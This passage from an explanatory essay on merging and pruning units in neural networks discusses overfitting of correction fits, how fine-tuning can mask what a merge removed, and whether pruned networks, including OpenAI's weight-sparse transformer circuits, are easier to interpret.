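The separate test inputs guard against overfitting. A fit that uses all the remaining units has one coefficient for each, so with 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs it can match the data perfectly by coincidence. *COEC* (2026) reports that least-squares corrections in large language models can fit a small data set too closely, and that how well the results generalize varies from model to model. A common remedy is a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. *COEC* restricts the permitted changes further.

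Rare inputs need a separate test because an average over all inputs can hide large errors on them. If puppies make up 1% of the photographs instead of 10%, merging B into A leaves a write weight of 1.02, and the error's standard deviation over all photographs is only 0.09. But the score of every puppy falls from 1.9 to 1.02, which is a slightly larger drop than when puppies made up 10%, even though the merge looks safer on average.

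Comparing outputs is also better than comparing accuracy, because a merge can change the outputs without changing the accuracy. For example, if the rest of the network adds 5 to the score for "dog", every puppy is still classified correctly after the merge.

Retraining should come last because it can hide what the merge removed. If a merge destroys an exclusive-or pair and the layer has spare units, further training may rebuild the same computation in them. Accuracy would then recover, and someone who saw only the final accuracy would conclude that the original pair had been redundant.

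*Taxonomy and Evaluation of Structured Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example of this masking. It compressed ResNet-18 with two methods that split each layer into smaller factors, and one of the methods used data to limit the damage. The compressed networks differed substantially in accuracy until fine-tuning made the difference negligible. *Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning* (2026) follows a better practice by fitting its corrections on a separate set of images and reporting each network's results before and after recalculating the stored averages that the network uses to normalize its activations.

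### Whether a smaller network is easier to understand

Removing an exact duplicate helps interpretation a little, because it leaves one unit to describe instead of two. If the fitted relation h_j = α + βh_i still holds on new and unusual inputs, any description of unit i's responses also covers unit j's.

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) found in *Frivolous Units* that both prunable and redundant units, as defined earlier, become more common as networks get wider. Farrugia-Roberts points out that the operations used in the paper to remove these units closely resemble the exact ones for tanh networks. The paper's finding is evidence that part of a wide network's apparent complexity is repetition, and that someone studying it could ignore many of its units.

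Past that point, removing more units can make the network harder to understand. When many units compensate for a removed one, each of their write weights changes slightly, and a unit that used to have one clear effect may acquire several small ones. A layer with fewer units may also have to represent more features per unit, which makes the features overlap.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) assumes that a network is better organized when different neurons represent different factors of the input. It finds pairs of neurons with similar responses in each layer, deletes one of each pair at random, fine-tunes the remaining network, and repeats the process. This could remove true duplicates, but the method doesn't compare write weights, so it would also break up a pair that computes a gated linear unit. Fine-tuning after each round may also reorganize the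 network, so understanding the final network wouldn't necessarily explain how the original worked.

Researchers at OpenAI have tried removing connections instead of units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned each model to the parts needed for one simple task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss. Larger models had a better tradeoff between capability and interpretability, so more units helped as long as each had few connections.

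One of these circuits determines whether a string in computer code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It first represents the two kinds of mark separately, then converts them into one signal for any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double, much like the sum-and-difference code described earlier. The circuit needs the first signal to find the earlier quotation mark and the second to copy its type. Pruning made this circuit easier to read by removing everything around it, but the second signal still represents the two marks as opposites.
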